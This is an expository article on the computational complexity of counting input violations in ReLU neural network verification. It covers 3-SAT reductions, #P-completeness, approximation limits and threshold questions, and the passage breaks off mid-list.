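# The computational complexity of counting a neural network's property violations

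## Counting violations, and the vocabulary of counting complexity

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove statements about a trained network's behavior on every input of some kind. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. The usual verification question is whether any input makes the network break a stated rule. Quantitative verification counts the inputs that do. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives a practical reason for counting them. If two networks both break a safety rule, a yes/no verifier cannot rank them, even if one fails on a single input and the other on half of all inputs.

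Computational complexity theory describes how hard it is to compute the number of violations. It classifies problems by how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger. Most of its vocabulary for counting dates from the 1970s and applies to neural networks with little change.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is a function built from layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, t), which keeps a positive sum t and replaces a negative one with 0.

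Take an alarm with two sensors, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 (quiet) or 1 (triggered). The network has two hidden neurons and one output:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ − 2h₂

The alarm sounds when y is at least ½. There are four possible inputs, so a pencil is enough:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | silent |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | sounds |
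| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | sounds |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | silent |

A *property* pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition on the network's outputs for those inputs. Here, the property is that y is at least ½ whenever x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, meaning that the alarm sounds if any sensor triggers. The property's *domain* is the set of inputs that meet the first condition, which here is three of the four inputs. A *violation* is an input in the domain whose output breaks the second condition. The only violation is (1, 1), where h₂ switches on and cancels h₁. The input (0, 0) also leaves the alarm silent, but it is outside the domain. The *violation count* is therefore 1, and the *violation rate*, which is the count divided by the number of inputs in the domain, is 1/3.

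Marzari and colleagues also interpret the violation rate as the probability of an unsafe output. This is correct if every input in the domain is equally likely, which is rarely guaranteed for real sensor data.

### Counts and volumes

A count needs a finite set of inputs. Suppose instead that the sensors can report any real number between 0 and 1, and let s = x₁ + x₂. For s between 1 and 2, the output is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, so a violation occurs whenever s exceeds 3/2. The domain is now half of the unit square, and the violations fill a triangle of area 1/8 in one corner. The triangle contains infinitely many points, but we can still measure its share of the domain, which is 1/8 divided by 1/2, or 25%. With more than two inputs, volume replaces area.

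A grid brings the count back, at the price of making it depend on the spacing:

| Inputs | Size of domain | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, spacing 1 | 3 points | 1 point | 33.3% |
| Grid, spacing 0.1 | 66 points | 15 points | 22.7% |
| Grid, spacing 0.01 | 5,151 points | 1,275 points | 24.8% |
| All real values | area 1/2 | area 1/8 | 25% |

Marzari and colleagues analyse their algorithms on such grids. Their two-input example has 8,951 violations among the 10,201 points of a grid with spacing 0.01, a rate of 87.7%. They argue that using a grid loses nothing in practice, because computers store numbers with limited precision anyway.

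Even so, a network can have violations when its violation volume is zero. Suppose the alarm sounds at any y above 0. The only remaining violation is then the corner point (1, 1), which has area zero. A yes/no verifier would report a violation, and the count on any grid that includes the corner would be 1, but the volume would be 0. The complexity classes for counting are defined for whole numbers, so a theorem about counts on a grid needs further argument before it applies to volumes.

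### Deciding whether a violation exists

Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the problem's description, here the number of bits needed to write down the network's weights and the property. An algorithm is efficient, or runs in *polynomial time*, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. **P** is the class of yes/no problems with an efficient algorithm. Checking whether a particular input violates the property is in P, since it takes one run of the network. Trying every input is not efficient, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input bits. A network that takes 100 bits as input has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, about 10³⁰.

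**NP** is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof, or certificate, that an efficient algorithm can check. "Is there a violation?" belongs to NP because the violating input is the proof. For real-valued inputs, the proof is usually a list of the neurons that are switched on, which reduces the rest of the problem to a set of linear inequalities that can be solved efficiently. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) traces the certificate arguments of the verification literature to this pattern. The opposite question, "Is the network free of violations?", belongs to coNP, the class in which every "no" has a short proof.

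A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. A proof that turns logical formulas into networks shows that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Almost everyone in the field believes that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, so hardness results of this kind are conditional.

Some questions about networks combine "there is" with "for all". For example, is there a single fixed disturbance that, when added to the sensor readings, causes a violation for all inputs in the domain? Exhibiting a disturbance is not enough to prove that the answer is yes, because someone must still check that it causes a violation for every input. The *polynomial hierarchy* is a sequence of complexity classes that starts from NP and coNP and adds one alternation between "there is" and "for all" at each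 level. For networks built from piecewise linear functions such as ReLU, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* places a broad family of properties with k alternating blocks of "there is" and "for all" at level k. Most theorists expect each level to be strictly harder than the one below, but this is also unproven.

Complexity theorists compare problems using an *oracle*, an imagined subroutine that answers one kind of question in a single step. Suppose an oracle answers "Is there a violation?" for a network with 100 binary inputs. We first ask about the whole domain. If the answer is yes, we ask again about only the inputs whose first bit is 0. A "yes" lets us set the first bit to 0, and a "no" means it has to be 1. We then fix the remaining bits one at a time in the same way. After 101 questions we have a complete violating input, so finding a violation is hardly more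 work than deciding whether one exists.

### Counting exactly

Valiant (1979), in *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent*, defined the class **#P** (pronounced "sharp P") using a nondeterministic machine, an idealised computer that follows every possible guess at once and accepts some of them. He added a device that "magically" prints the number of accepted guesses. #P is the class of counting problems that such machines can solve in polynomial time. For a network, each guess is an input, the machine accepts the inputs that are violations, and the device prints the violation count. Goldberg and Jerrum (1999), in *Counting unlabelled subtrees of a tree is #P-complete*, explain that #P is to counting problems what NP is to decision problems. The difficulty is in computing the count, which is never long to write down, since a count of up to 2¹⁰⁰ fits in 101 binary digits.

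A problem is *#P-hard* if an oracle for it would make every problem in #P efficiently solvable, and *#P-complete* if it also belongs to #P. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a count above zero shows that one does.

To show that a new counting problem is hard, one translates a known hard problem into it. The strictest translation is a *parsimonious reduction*, which runs in polynomial time and preserves the number of solutions, so that, for example, a formula with 17 satisfying assignments becomes a network with exactly 17 violations. Because it preserves whether the count is zero, it also transfers the hardness of the decision problem, which is to determine whether any solution exists. *Counting Problems* (Trevisan, 2010) also describes a looser kind of reduction, in which an algorithm may query an oracle several times and do arithmetic on the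 answers. Under this kind, a counting problem can be #P-complete even though its decision problem is easy.

Valiant showed that counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. One of his examples is a formula of clauses joined by "and", such as (a or b) and (not-a or c). Such a formula is easy to make false, since setting a and b to false makes the first clause fail. But with n variables, the number of falsifying assignments is 2ⁿ minus the number of satisfying ones, so counting the falsifying assignments is as hard as counting the satisfying ones, which is #P-complete. Valiant called this example artificial. His main theorem covers a natural case, the number of ways to pair n workers with n jobs when each worker can do only some of the jobs. An efficient algorithm finds such a pairing whenever one exists, but counting the pairings is #P-complete.

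The class **PP** lies between deciding and counting. It consists of problems where the task is to determine whether more than half of the candidate proofs are valid. For a network with binary inputs, this means determining whether more than half of the inputs violate the property. The answer is yes or no, but it depends on the number of violations. A "yes" has no evident short proof, since a list of half the inputs would be far too long.

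In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give complete problems for these classes using ReLU networks with three neurons per layer and a single input that ranges over 2ⁿ coded values. Deciding whether any of those values gives output zero is NP-complete, counting how many do is #P-complete, and deciding whether more than half do is PP-complete. The paper leaves open whether the counting and majority results extend to all real inputs between 0 and 1, so the gap between counts and volumes appears here too.

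### Estimating

An estimate may be enough, and randomness helps to get one. If a network is guaranteed either to have no violations or to violate its property on at least half of the domain, running it on random inputs can distinguish the two cases. A single violation proves that the answer is "yes, there are violations". If violations exist, the probability that 20 independent random inputs all miss them is below one in a million. **RP**, for randomized polynomial time, is the class of yes/no problems with an efficient algorithm that never gives a false "yes" and detects a true one with probability at least ½. **BPP** allows errors in both directions, provided that each answer is right with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer makes the error arbitrarily small. Deciding whether a violation rate is below 10% or above 20%, given a guarantee that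 one of the two holds, is a BPP kind of task.

Without such guarantees, the quality of an estimate depends on how one measures its error. An estimate has *additive error* η if it lies within η of the true violation rate, and *relative error* ε if it lies between (1 − ε) and (1 + ε) times the true rate.

Suppose the true violation rate is one in a billion. An estimate of 0 ± 0.01 is correct but gives almost no information, because it allows any rate up to 1%. A system that handles a million random inputs a day would meet one violation in about three years at the true rate, but ten thousand a day at a rate of 1%. An estimate with a relative error of 10% would put the rate between 0.9 and 1.1 in a billion. Random sampling can achieve a small additive error with little computation, but achieving a small relative error when violations are rare takes much more.

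Uninformative estimates occur in practice. Marzari and colleagues ran their estimator on five networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, with a property that all five satisfy everywhere, so the true violation rate was 0%. For one network the estimator returned an interval of 0% to 2.26%, which is correct but does not rule out violations on one input in fifty.

The standard benchmark for good estimation is the fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme, or **FPRAS**. For any ε the user picks, it achieves relative error ε with high probability, in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. Each additional digit of accuracy therefore multiplies the running time by a roughly fixed factor.

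Bakali (2018) states in *On randomized counting versus randomised decision* that a problem in #P whose decision version is NP-complete has no FPRAS unless NP equals RP, which few theorists believe. If the count is zero, an estimate within a factor (1 ± ε) of it must also be zero, and if the count is 1 or more, the estimate must be positive (for ε below 1). A relative-error estimate therefore shows whether a violation exists. The bit-by-bit search can use such estimates in place of the oracle to find a candidate input, and running the network once on that input rules out a false "yes". An FPRAS would thus solve an NP-complete problem with the one-sided error of RP.

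If the decision problem is easy, this obstacle disappears, but an FPRAS does not automatically follow. Valiant and Trevisan between them supply the classic cases. (A spanning tree is a set of links that connects every point of a network diagram without forming a loop.)

| What to count | Find one | Count exactly | Estimate with relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying assignments, three terms per clause | NP-complete | #P-complete | no FPRAS unless NP = RP |
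| Satisfying assignments, two terms per clause | easy | #P-complete | NP-hard |
| Pairings of workers with jobs | easy | #P-complete | FPRAS exists |
| Spanning trees | easy | easy | unnecessary |

The result in one column does not determine the result in the next. For each kind of network, we therefore have to ask separately how hard it is to find a violation or establish that there is none, to count the violations exactly, and to estimate their number with a given kind of error.

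## A network that checks a logical formula

A small ReLU network can check whether a proposed solution to a logical formula is correct. Any method that finds or counts violations in ReLU networks can therefore also find or count a formula's solutions. Finding and counting these solutions are the standard hard problems for NP and #P, respectively, so finding a violation is NP-complete and counting violations over a finite set of inputs is #P-complete.

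The formulas are in *3-CNF*. A *literal* is a variable or its negation, a *clause* joins three literals with "or", and the formula joins its clauses with "and". An assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula if every clause contains at least one true literal. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a satisfying assignment exists.

### From clauses to neurons

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, published the translation on which later work builds. Their paper is mainly about an algorithm for verifying ReLU networks, and the translation is in an appendix. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it has three parts:

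- The negation of x is 1 − x.
- A clause with literals a, b and c has the value 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)).
- The output y is the sum of the clause values.

If all three literals of a clause are 0, the maximum is 1 and the clause has value 0. Otherwise, the maximum is 0 and the clause has value 1. Extra true literals make no difference, because max(0, t) replaces negative values with 0. Without that cut-off, a clause with three true literals would contribute 3 to the sum and could offset two clauses with no true literals.

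On binary inputs, y is thus the number of satisfied clauses. For a formula with m clauses, let the property be y < m. An input violates this property exactly when it satisfies the formula.

Take (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not-x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃), which has two clauses:

| x₁ x₂ x₃ | First clause | Second clause | y | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
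| 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |

The formula has six satisfying assignments, and the network has the same six inputs as its violations, a violation rate of 75%. Multiplying out the negations gives the whole network in one line:

y = 2 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1)

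The network needs one hidden neuron per clause, and writing it down takes time proportional to the formula's length. The translation is therefore a parsimonious reduction on binary inputs.

### Half-true inputs

The translation fails for networks that accept real numbers, as most do. Three variables allow eight different clauses, one for each pattern of negations. The formula that joins all eight is unsatisfiable, since every assignment makes exactly one of them false. But if all three inputs are ½, every literal equals ½, negated or not. The literals in each clause then add up to 3/2, so every clause has value 1 and y is 8, which means the network has a violation even though the formula has no solution.

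The violations fill an octahedron around the centre of the cube of inputs, given by |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| + |x₃ − ½| ≤ ½, which takes up one sixth of the volume. On a grid with spacing 0.1, they make up 231 of the 1,331 points. The share of violations is also wrong for satisfiable formulas. In the two-clause example, violations fill 2/3 of the cube but make up 3/4 of the binary inputs.

The network itself has to reject values between 0 and 1, because a property cannot restrict inputs to binary values. In this literature, properties constrain the inputs with linear inequalities that must all hold, and any region defined this way that contains 0 and 1 also contains everything between them.

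Katz and colleagues tried to achieve this with an extra *gadget*, a small piece of network with one job, on each input. For a small constant ε, the gadget computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), and a point counts as a violation only if every gadget's result lies between 0 and ε. They claimed that this forces each x to lie within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that for any ε up to ½, every x from 0 to 1 meets this condition. The point (½, ½, ½) therefore still passes, so the eight-clause formula still produces a violation and the published reduction was incorrect. Requiring each gadget's result to be at least ε/2 as well would keep x close to 0 or 1, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, acknowledge that an extended version of the *Reluplex* paper repairs this half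 of the proof.

The gadget that Sälzer and Lange put in its place is

z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½.

The two maxima add up to the distance between x and ½, so z is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. An input now counts as a violation if every gadget outputs 0 and y equals m. The violations among all real inputs are then exactly the satisfying assignments.

They also fit the check into a network with one hidden layer and a single output. For n variables with values between 0 and 1, the output is the sum of the distances |xᵢ − ½| minus the sum of the terms max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)), one for each clause, where a, b and c are the values of the clause's literals. The distances add up to at most n/2, and reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The clause terms are never negative, and are all zero only if the literals in every clause add up to at least 1. The output is therefore n/2 at the satisfying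 assignments and lower everywhere else. The two-clause example takes eight hidden neurons, and its output is 3/2 at the six solutions, ½ at the two remaining corners of the cube and 0 at the centre.

So verification is hard even for shallow networks. Sälzer and Lange prove that it is NP-hard even when each ReLU neuron has only one input with a non-zero weight, and also when the network's weights and constants take only three values (zero, one negative and one positive). Bournez, Cohen and colleagues show that it remains hard for networks with only three neurons per layer.

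### A network that rounds its inputs

The violations in these repaired networks are isolated points. If we move one coordinate of a solution by a billionth, the violation disappears. The hardness might therefore come only from having to hit these points exactly.

Wurm's construction in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* removes that suspicion. It uses *clamping*, which replaces any number below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1. Clamping a number t takes two ReLU neurons, since the result equals max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1). For a variable with input z, the positive literal is 2(z − ½) clamped, and the negated literal is 2(½ − z) clamped. At most one of the two is above 0, and both are 0 at z = ½. The value of a clause is the clamped sum of its literals, and the output M is the sum of the clause values. With n variables and m clauses, the network has two hidden layers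 and 4n + 2m + 1 neurons, not counting its inputs.

On binary inputs, M is again the number of satisfied clauses. For any other input, suppose each coordinate is rounded to 0 or 1, with ½ going to 0. A literal that is false after rounding had the value 0 before rounding, so a clause that the rounded input does not satisfy adds nothing to M. M is therefore at most the number of clauses that the rounded input satisfies. For the eight-clause formula, M is at most 7 everywhere, and it is 0 at (½, ½, ½).

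M reaches m if the formula has a solution and never exceeds m − 1 otherwise, so we can call an input a violation whenever M is at least m − ½. Each solution is then surrounded by a region of violations with positive volume, and deciding whether a violation exists remains NP-hard even if violations must persist under small changes to the input.

The regions differ in size, however. Consider the single clause (x₁ or x₂ or x₃). Among the inputs that round to (1, 1, 1), 47 out of every 48 by volume are violations, because the contributions of the three true literals can add up to ½. Among those that round to (1, 0, 0), only half are. The total volume of violations is positive exactly when the formula has a solution, but it does not directly give the number of solutions.

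### Derivation: solutions as equal volumes

A change to the network makes all the regions equal. The derivation below uses the gadgets above rather than a cited theorem, and readers can check each step by hand.

Let the inputs range over the reals from 0 to 1. We read any value in [0, 1/3] as false and any value in [2/3, 1] as true, and we penalise the values in between. The reading function is

b(x) = 3·max(0, x − 1/3) − 3·max(0, x − 2/3),

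which is 0 up to 1/3, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from 2/3 onwards. The penalty is a "hat" function,

h(x) = max(0, x − 1/3) − 2·max(0, x − ½) + max(0, x − 2/3),

which is 0 outside the middle third and positive inside it, with a peak of 1/6 at x = ½.

Now feed b(x₁), …, b(xₙ) into the original clause gadgets and subtract the penalties:

y = (sum of the clause values) − (h(x₁) + … + h(xₙ))

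No clause value exceeds 1 and no penalty is negative, so y is at most m. It equals m only if every penalty is 0 and every clause has value 1. Zero penalties mean that every xᵢ lies in one of the outer thirds, so that every b(xᵢ) is exactly 0 or 1, and on such values the clause gadgets are correct. The inputs with y ≥ m therefore form one small cube for each satisfying assignment. Each cube has side 1/3 and volume 1/3ⁿ, and no two of them touch, so

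violating volume = (number of satisfying assignments) / 3ⁿ.

For the two-clause example, this is 6/27, or about 22%. For the eight-clause formula it is 0, and the point (½, ½, ½) now gives 8 − 3/6 = 7.5, which is below 8. The network needs 3n + m + 1 ReLU neurons in two hidden layers: three for each input, one for each clause and one to carry the penalties forward.

Multiplying the exact violating volume by 3ⁿ gives the number of solutions, so computing the volume is #P-hard. The problem is not #P-complete, because #P contains only functions whose values are whole numbers. Estimating the volume with additive error below 1/(2·3ⁿ) is just as hard, because multiplying the estimate by 3ⁿ and rounding gives the correct count. An estimate of the volume within a factor (1 ± ε) gives an estimate of the count within the same factor, so the violation volume of ReLU networks has no FPRAS unless NP =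 RP.

The difficulty of computing the exact violating volume does not depend on violations being rare. With a penalised band of width 1/3 and 100 variables, even a formula that every assignment satisfies gives a volume of only (2/3)¹⁰⁰, about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. If we narrow the band to 1/n, where n is the number of variables, each cube has side (1 − 1/n)/2. For 100 variables, the violating volume is then about 0.37 times the violation rate on binary inputs, and it is just as hard to compute exactly.

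### A short proof that a violation exists

NP-completeness also requires membership in NP. Katz and colleagues used the violating input as the certificate, the short proof that a violation exists. Sälzer and Lange objected that a real number can have infinitely many digits. An input is a valid certificate only if its length is at most polynomial in the length of the problem, and *Reluplex* gives no argument for such a bound.

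Their certificate is instead the list of switched-on neurons, or *activation pattern*. A neuron is on if its weighted sum is at least 0 and off if the sum is at most 0. A network with k ReLU neurons has a pattern of k bits. To check a pattern:

1. Replace each neuron marked "on" by its weighted sum, and add the condition that the sum is at least 0.
2. Replace each neuron marked "off" by the constant 0, and add the condition that its weighted sum is at most 0.
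3. Add the linear inequalities that describe a violation.
4. Solve the resulting system.

The replacements remove every maximum, so all the conditions are linear, and solving a system of linear inequalities (a *linear program*) takes polynomial time. In the two-clause network, the pattern "both off" gives the conditions x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1 and x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≤ 1, and fixes y at 2. Any solution of the system, such as (0, 0, 1), is a violation. Conversely, every violation has a pattern, so if a violation exists, some pattern passes the check.

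The difficulty comes from the number of ReLU neurons. If that number is fixed, trying every on/off pattern solves the problem in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. Twenty neurons have about a million patterns, while the 300 in each ACAS Xu network have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The algorithm in *Reluplex* sets a neuron to on or off only when necessary, and on these networks its deepest chain of such decisions stayed well below 300.

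The original certificate is sound. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length. Sälzer and Lange used this in 2022 to show that every network with a violation has a violation of polynomial length, and they extended the argument to every activation function made of finitely many straight pieces. Wurm instead derives NP membership from a theorem that Sontag proved in 1985 about formulas that contain only addition and comparison of real numbers.

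All these arguments work only if the weights are known constants. If the weights are also uncertain, for example because a fault may have altered a chip's memory, the conditions are no longer linear because they multiply unknown weights by unknown neuron values. Wurm shows that finding a violation is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for networks without ReLUs.

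### What counting needs beyond NP-completeness

Marzari and colleagues point out that the NP-completeness of finding a violation does not, in general, make counting violations #P-complete. An NP-hardness proof only has to turn a formula with no solutions into a network with no violations, and a formula with some solutions into a network with some violations. A reduction that produced five violations from a formula with one solution, and also five from a formula with six, would still prove NP-hardness, but a count of five would not show which formula the network came from. Wurm's rounding network is a real example of a valid reduction that distorts the count.

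Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete. They observe that the translation in *Reluplex* is parsimonious, meaning that it matches the formula's solutions one to one with the network's violations, so counting violations is at least as hard as counting solutions.

Their proof assumes inputs of 0 and 1, and under that assumption it is correct. They add that a discretisation with a small ε extends it to a range of values, and that any input with output m must be binary. The eight-clause formula contradicts the second statement as soon as ½ is an allowed input, as the 231 false violations on the grid with spacing 0.1 show. This gap closes with the tools already described. With the one-layer network of Sälzer and Lange, the violations are exactly the satisfying assignments on every grid that contains 0 and 1, so counting is #P-hard on all of these grids, and relative-error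 estimates are out of reach unless NP = RP. (Binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, need a separate proof.)

Completeness also requires the counting problem to be in #P, where the choice of certificate matters in a way it did not for NP. A #P function counts certificates, so each violation must have exactly one. Activation patterns can't serve as these certificates because different violations can share a pattern. In the two-clause example, all six binary violations switch both neurons off, so counting patterns would give 1 instead of 6.

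The certificates therefore have to be the inputs, which brings back the problem of length. Membership in #P requires two things:

- **A finite set of short inputs.** With n binary inputs, a certificate has n bits. On a grid with 2ᵏ values per input, it has kn bits. Over all real inputs there may be infinitely many violations.
- **Fast evaluation.** A machine must be able to run the network and test the property in polynomial time. For ReLU networks with rational weights this holds, because each layer only multiplies by constants, adds and compares. The numbers get longer from layer to layer, but by an amount that the length of that layer's weights limits.

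Together with the reduction, this shows that counting a ReLU network's violations on a grid is #P-complete. The problem is therefore no harder than counting the solutions of a formula.

### Arithmetic with finite precision

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that finding a violation remains NP-complete for *quantised* networks, whose weights and computations use numbers of a fixed width in bits. The problem is therefore hard even with the finite set of numbers a computer uses. Membership in NP is easier to prove than with exact arithmetic, because an input has a known length and can serve as its own certificate. The hardness proof reuses the reduction from 3-SAT. The reduction's weights are numbers such as 0, ½ and 1, which any reasonable format represents exactly, and its sums never exceed the number of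 clauses, so a formula with 1,000 clauses needs only about ten bits for the whole-number part.

Alsmann and colleagues treat only the decision problem, but the result for counting follows directly for *fixed-point* numbers, which are evenly spaced. All sums in the Sälzer–Lange network are then exact, so solutions and violations still match one to one, and counting is #P-complete.

Floating-point numbers need more care because they are densely spaced near 0. For an input such as 10⁻²⁰, ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds ½ − x to ½, so the gadget gives the same output as for an exact 0. Each solution that contains a 0 then gains many false copies, which inflate the count but don't change the answer to the decision problem. The gadget x − max(0, 2x − 1) avoids this error. It equals x below ½ and 1 − x above it, and floating-point arithmetic computes both without rounding, so the result is 0 only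 at 0 and 1.

The case is harder when the width is not built into the network. Suppose the network has exact rational weights, and the width at which to run it, b bits, is given separately. Writing down b takes few digits, so a seven-digit b can require numbers a million bits long. For properties made of linear inequalities, Alsmann and colleagues state that finding a violation is still NP-complete. Their brief proof of this uses a bound on the length of solutions from exact arithmetic, and does not discuss solutions such as the rounded value of 1/3, which uses every available bit.

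The complexity rises when the property may also refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs. The problem is then complete for **PSPACE**, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. The result holds for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers whose exponent has a constant width, but the exact complexity for general floating-point numbers is open. Henzinger and colleagues proved the PSPACE lower bound in 2021. Alsmann and colleagues argue that readers wrongly attributed it to quantisation, and that the richer language for properties causes it. Their own results suggest that the bound depends on both, since the problem with the same bit-level properties remains NP-complete if the network already stores its weights at the width in question.

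When the width is stated separately, counting can fall outside #P even for the simplest properties. At a million bits per number, a network with one input has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ violations, and writing down their number can take a million binary digits. As the width grows, the number of digits can exceed any polynomial in the length of the instruction, which a #P problem does not allow. Real hardware uses widths of 8 to 64 bits, so inputs are short and counting the violations of a quantised ReLU network is in #P.

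## What an exact count would let us decide

Counting a ReLU network's violations on a grid is #P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems in #P, a class of counting problems. To compare it with yes/no problems, suppose we had an *exact counter*, an oracle that returns the violation count of any ReLU network. We could use it to decide whether a violation exists, and also to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time. Some of these problems are questions about networks that we probably couldn't answer with polynomially many calls to a yes/no verifier.

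To keep the arithmetic simple, take networks with n binary inputs, all 2ⁿ of which are in the property's domain.

### Is the violation rate above one half?

This question belongs to PP by definition, with the inputs as candidate proofs. It stays in PP even if the domain covers only some of the inputs and nobody knows how many. To show this, we can give each input two candidate proofs. Both are valid if the input is a violation, neither is valid if it is safe, and exactly one is valid if it is outside the domain. Inputs outside the domain then add equal numbers of valid and invalid proofs, so they don't affect which kind is in the majority.

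*MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* (Akmal and Williams, 2021) credits the matching hardness result to Gill and Simon, who introduced PP in the 1970s and proved that it is PP-complete to decide whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula of clauses joined by "and". Deciding whether more than half do is equally hard. The clause gadget from *Reluplex* works for clauses of any length, so it can turn every such formula into a network with one violation per solution. Deciding whether a violation rate is above one half is therefore PP-complete.

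The hardness depends on long clauses. If every clause has at most three literals, Akmal and Williams can decide in linear time whether at least half of the assignments satisfy the formula. A three-literal clause on three different variables rules out one assignment in eight. If six such clauses have no variables in common, at most (7/8)⁶, or about 45%, of assignments satisfy them all, so the answer is "no" as soon as we find six. If we cannot find six, there is a set of at most 15 variables that includes at least one from every clause. We can try every setting of those variables, at most 32,768 in total, and each setting leaves clauses of at most two literals. Counting is still hard for two-literal clauses, so the full algorithm needs further arguments about clauses that share variables.

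The same method works for any fixed number of literals per clause and any fixed fraction of the assignments. But the result is fragile:

- With four literals per clause, deciding whether *more than* half of the assignments satisfy the formula is NP-complete, although "at least half" remains easy.
- With four literals per clause and a single extra clause of unlimited length, "at least half" is PP-complete again.

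The usual way of shortening clauses to three literals does not help to prove hardness, although it preserves the number of solutions. It adds variables, and 20 extra variables shrink the solutions' share of all assignments by a factor of a million. (The proof by Bournez and colleagues of their majority result for networks with three neurons per layer starts from the three-literal problem, so it needs a different starting point.)

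### Other thresholds, and then the count itself

Adding an input can move the threshold. Suppose a network's output v is 1 for violations and 0 for all other inputs. For the formula networks, v = max(0, y − m + 1) gives such an output, where m is the number of clauses. We add one dummy input d, and we want the new network to behave like the old one when d is 0 and to have exactly t violations when d is 1, where we choose t.

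To get exactly t violations, read the other inputs as the binary digits of a number N between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1, and let

g = max(0, t − N) − max(0, t − 1 − N),

which is 1 if N is below t and 0 otherwise. The new output is

w = max(0, v − d) + max(0, g + d − 1).

For d = 0 this equals v, and for d = 1 it equals g. If the old network has V violations among its 2ⁿ inputs, the new one has V + t among its 2ⁿ⁺¹ inputs. More than half of the new inputs are violations exactly when V > 2ⁿ − t, so we set t = 2ⁿ − s to test whether V > s.

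Akmal and Williams describe this construction for formulas. With more dummy inputs, it also works in the other direction, turning a question about a threshold of one half into one about another fixed threshold. Six dummy inputs are enough for a threshold of 1%. Deciding whether the violation rate is above ρ is therefore PP-complete for every fixed fraction ρ strictly between 0 and 1. The problem is easier at the two ends, where deciding whether the rate is above 0 is the ordinary NP question and deciding whether it equals 1 is in coNP.

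Threshold questions also give the exact count, by binary search. The two-clause network with three inputs has six violations. We start with the range from 0 to 8 and narrow it:

| Question about V | t | Violations after padding, out of 16 | Above half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 4? | 4 | 10 | yes |
| More than 6? | 2 | 8 | no |
| More than 5? | 3 | 9 | yes |

Only V = 6 fits all three answers. In general there are 2ⁿ + 1 possible counts, and each question halves the range, so n + 1 questions are enough, or 101 for a network with 100 binary inputs. Conversely, one exact count is enough to answer any threshold question. A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve the same problems with an oracle for PP as with an oracle for #P.

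### From "there is" to "an odd number of"

In 1991, Toda proved that a polynomial-time algorithm with an exact counter can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. This was surprising because counting does not seem to involve alternating between "there is" and "for all". The proof first replaces "there is" and "for all" with "an odd number of", which introduces randomness, and then uses one exact count to remove that randomness.

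An odd count shows that a solution exists, but an even count is ambiguous, since the two-clause formula has six solutions and an unsatisfiable formula has zero. We can resolve this by removing solutions at random until an odd number is left. For example, requiring x₁ = 0 in the two-clause formula leaves three of the six solutions: 001, 010 and 011. If a formula has no solutions, the count stays at zero, which is even.

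Valiant and Vazirani showed in 1986 how to do this without knowing the solutions. Their random conditions are parity conditions, each requiring the sum of a random subset of the variables to be even or odd, with the parity chosen by a coin flip. Each condition keeps any particular solution with probability ½. For a formula with n variables, the method picks the number of conditions, m, at random between 2 and n + 1. With probability at least 1/n, the number of solutions lies between 2ᵐ⁻² and 2ᵐ⁻¹. In that case, the expected number of surviving solutions, e, is between ¼ and ½, and the probability that exactly one survives is at least e − e², which is at least 3/16. The usual statement of the result rounds the overall probability down to 1/(8n).

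For 100 variables this is only 1 in 800, so the construction repeats the attempt with fresh conditions and asks whether any attempt left an odd number. Three rules turn such combinations into a single count:

- **Not.** Adding one artificial solution to a count F changes its parity, so "not" becomes F + 1.
- **And.** Two formulas on separate variables have F × G joint solutions, which is odd only if F and G are both odd.
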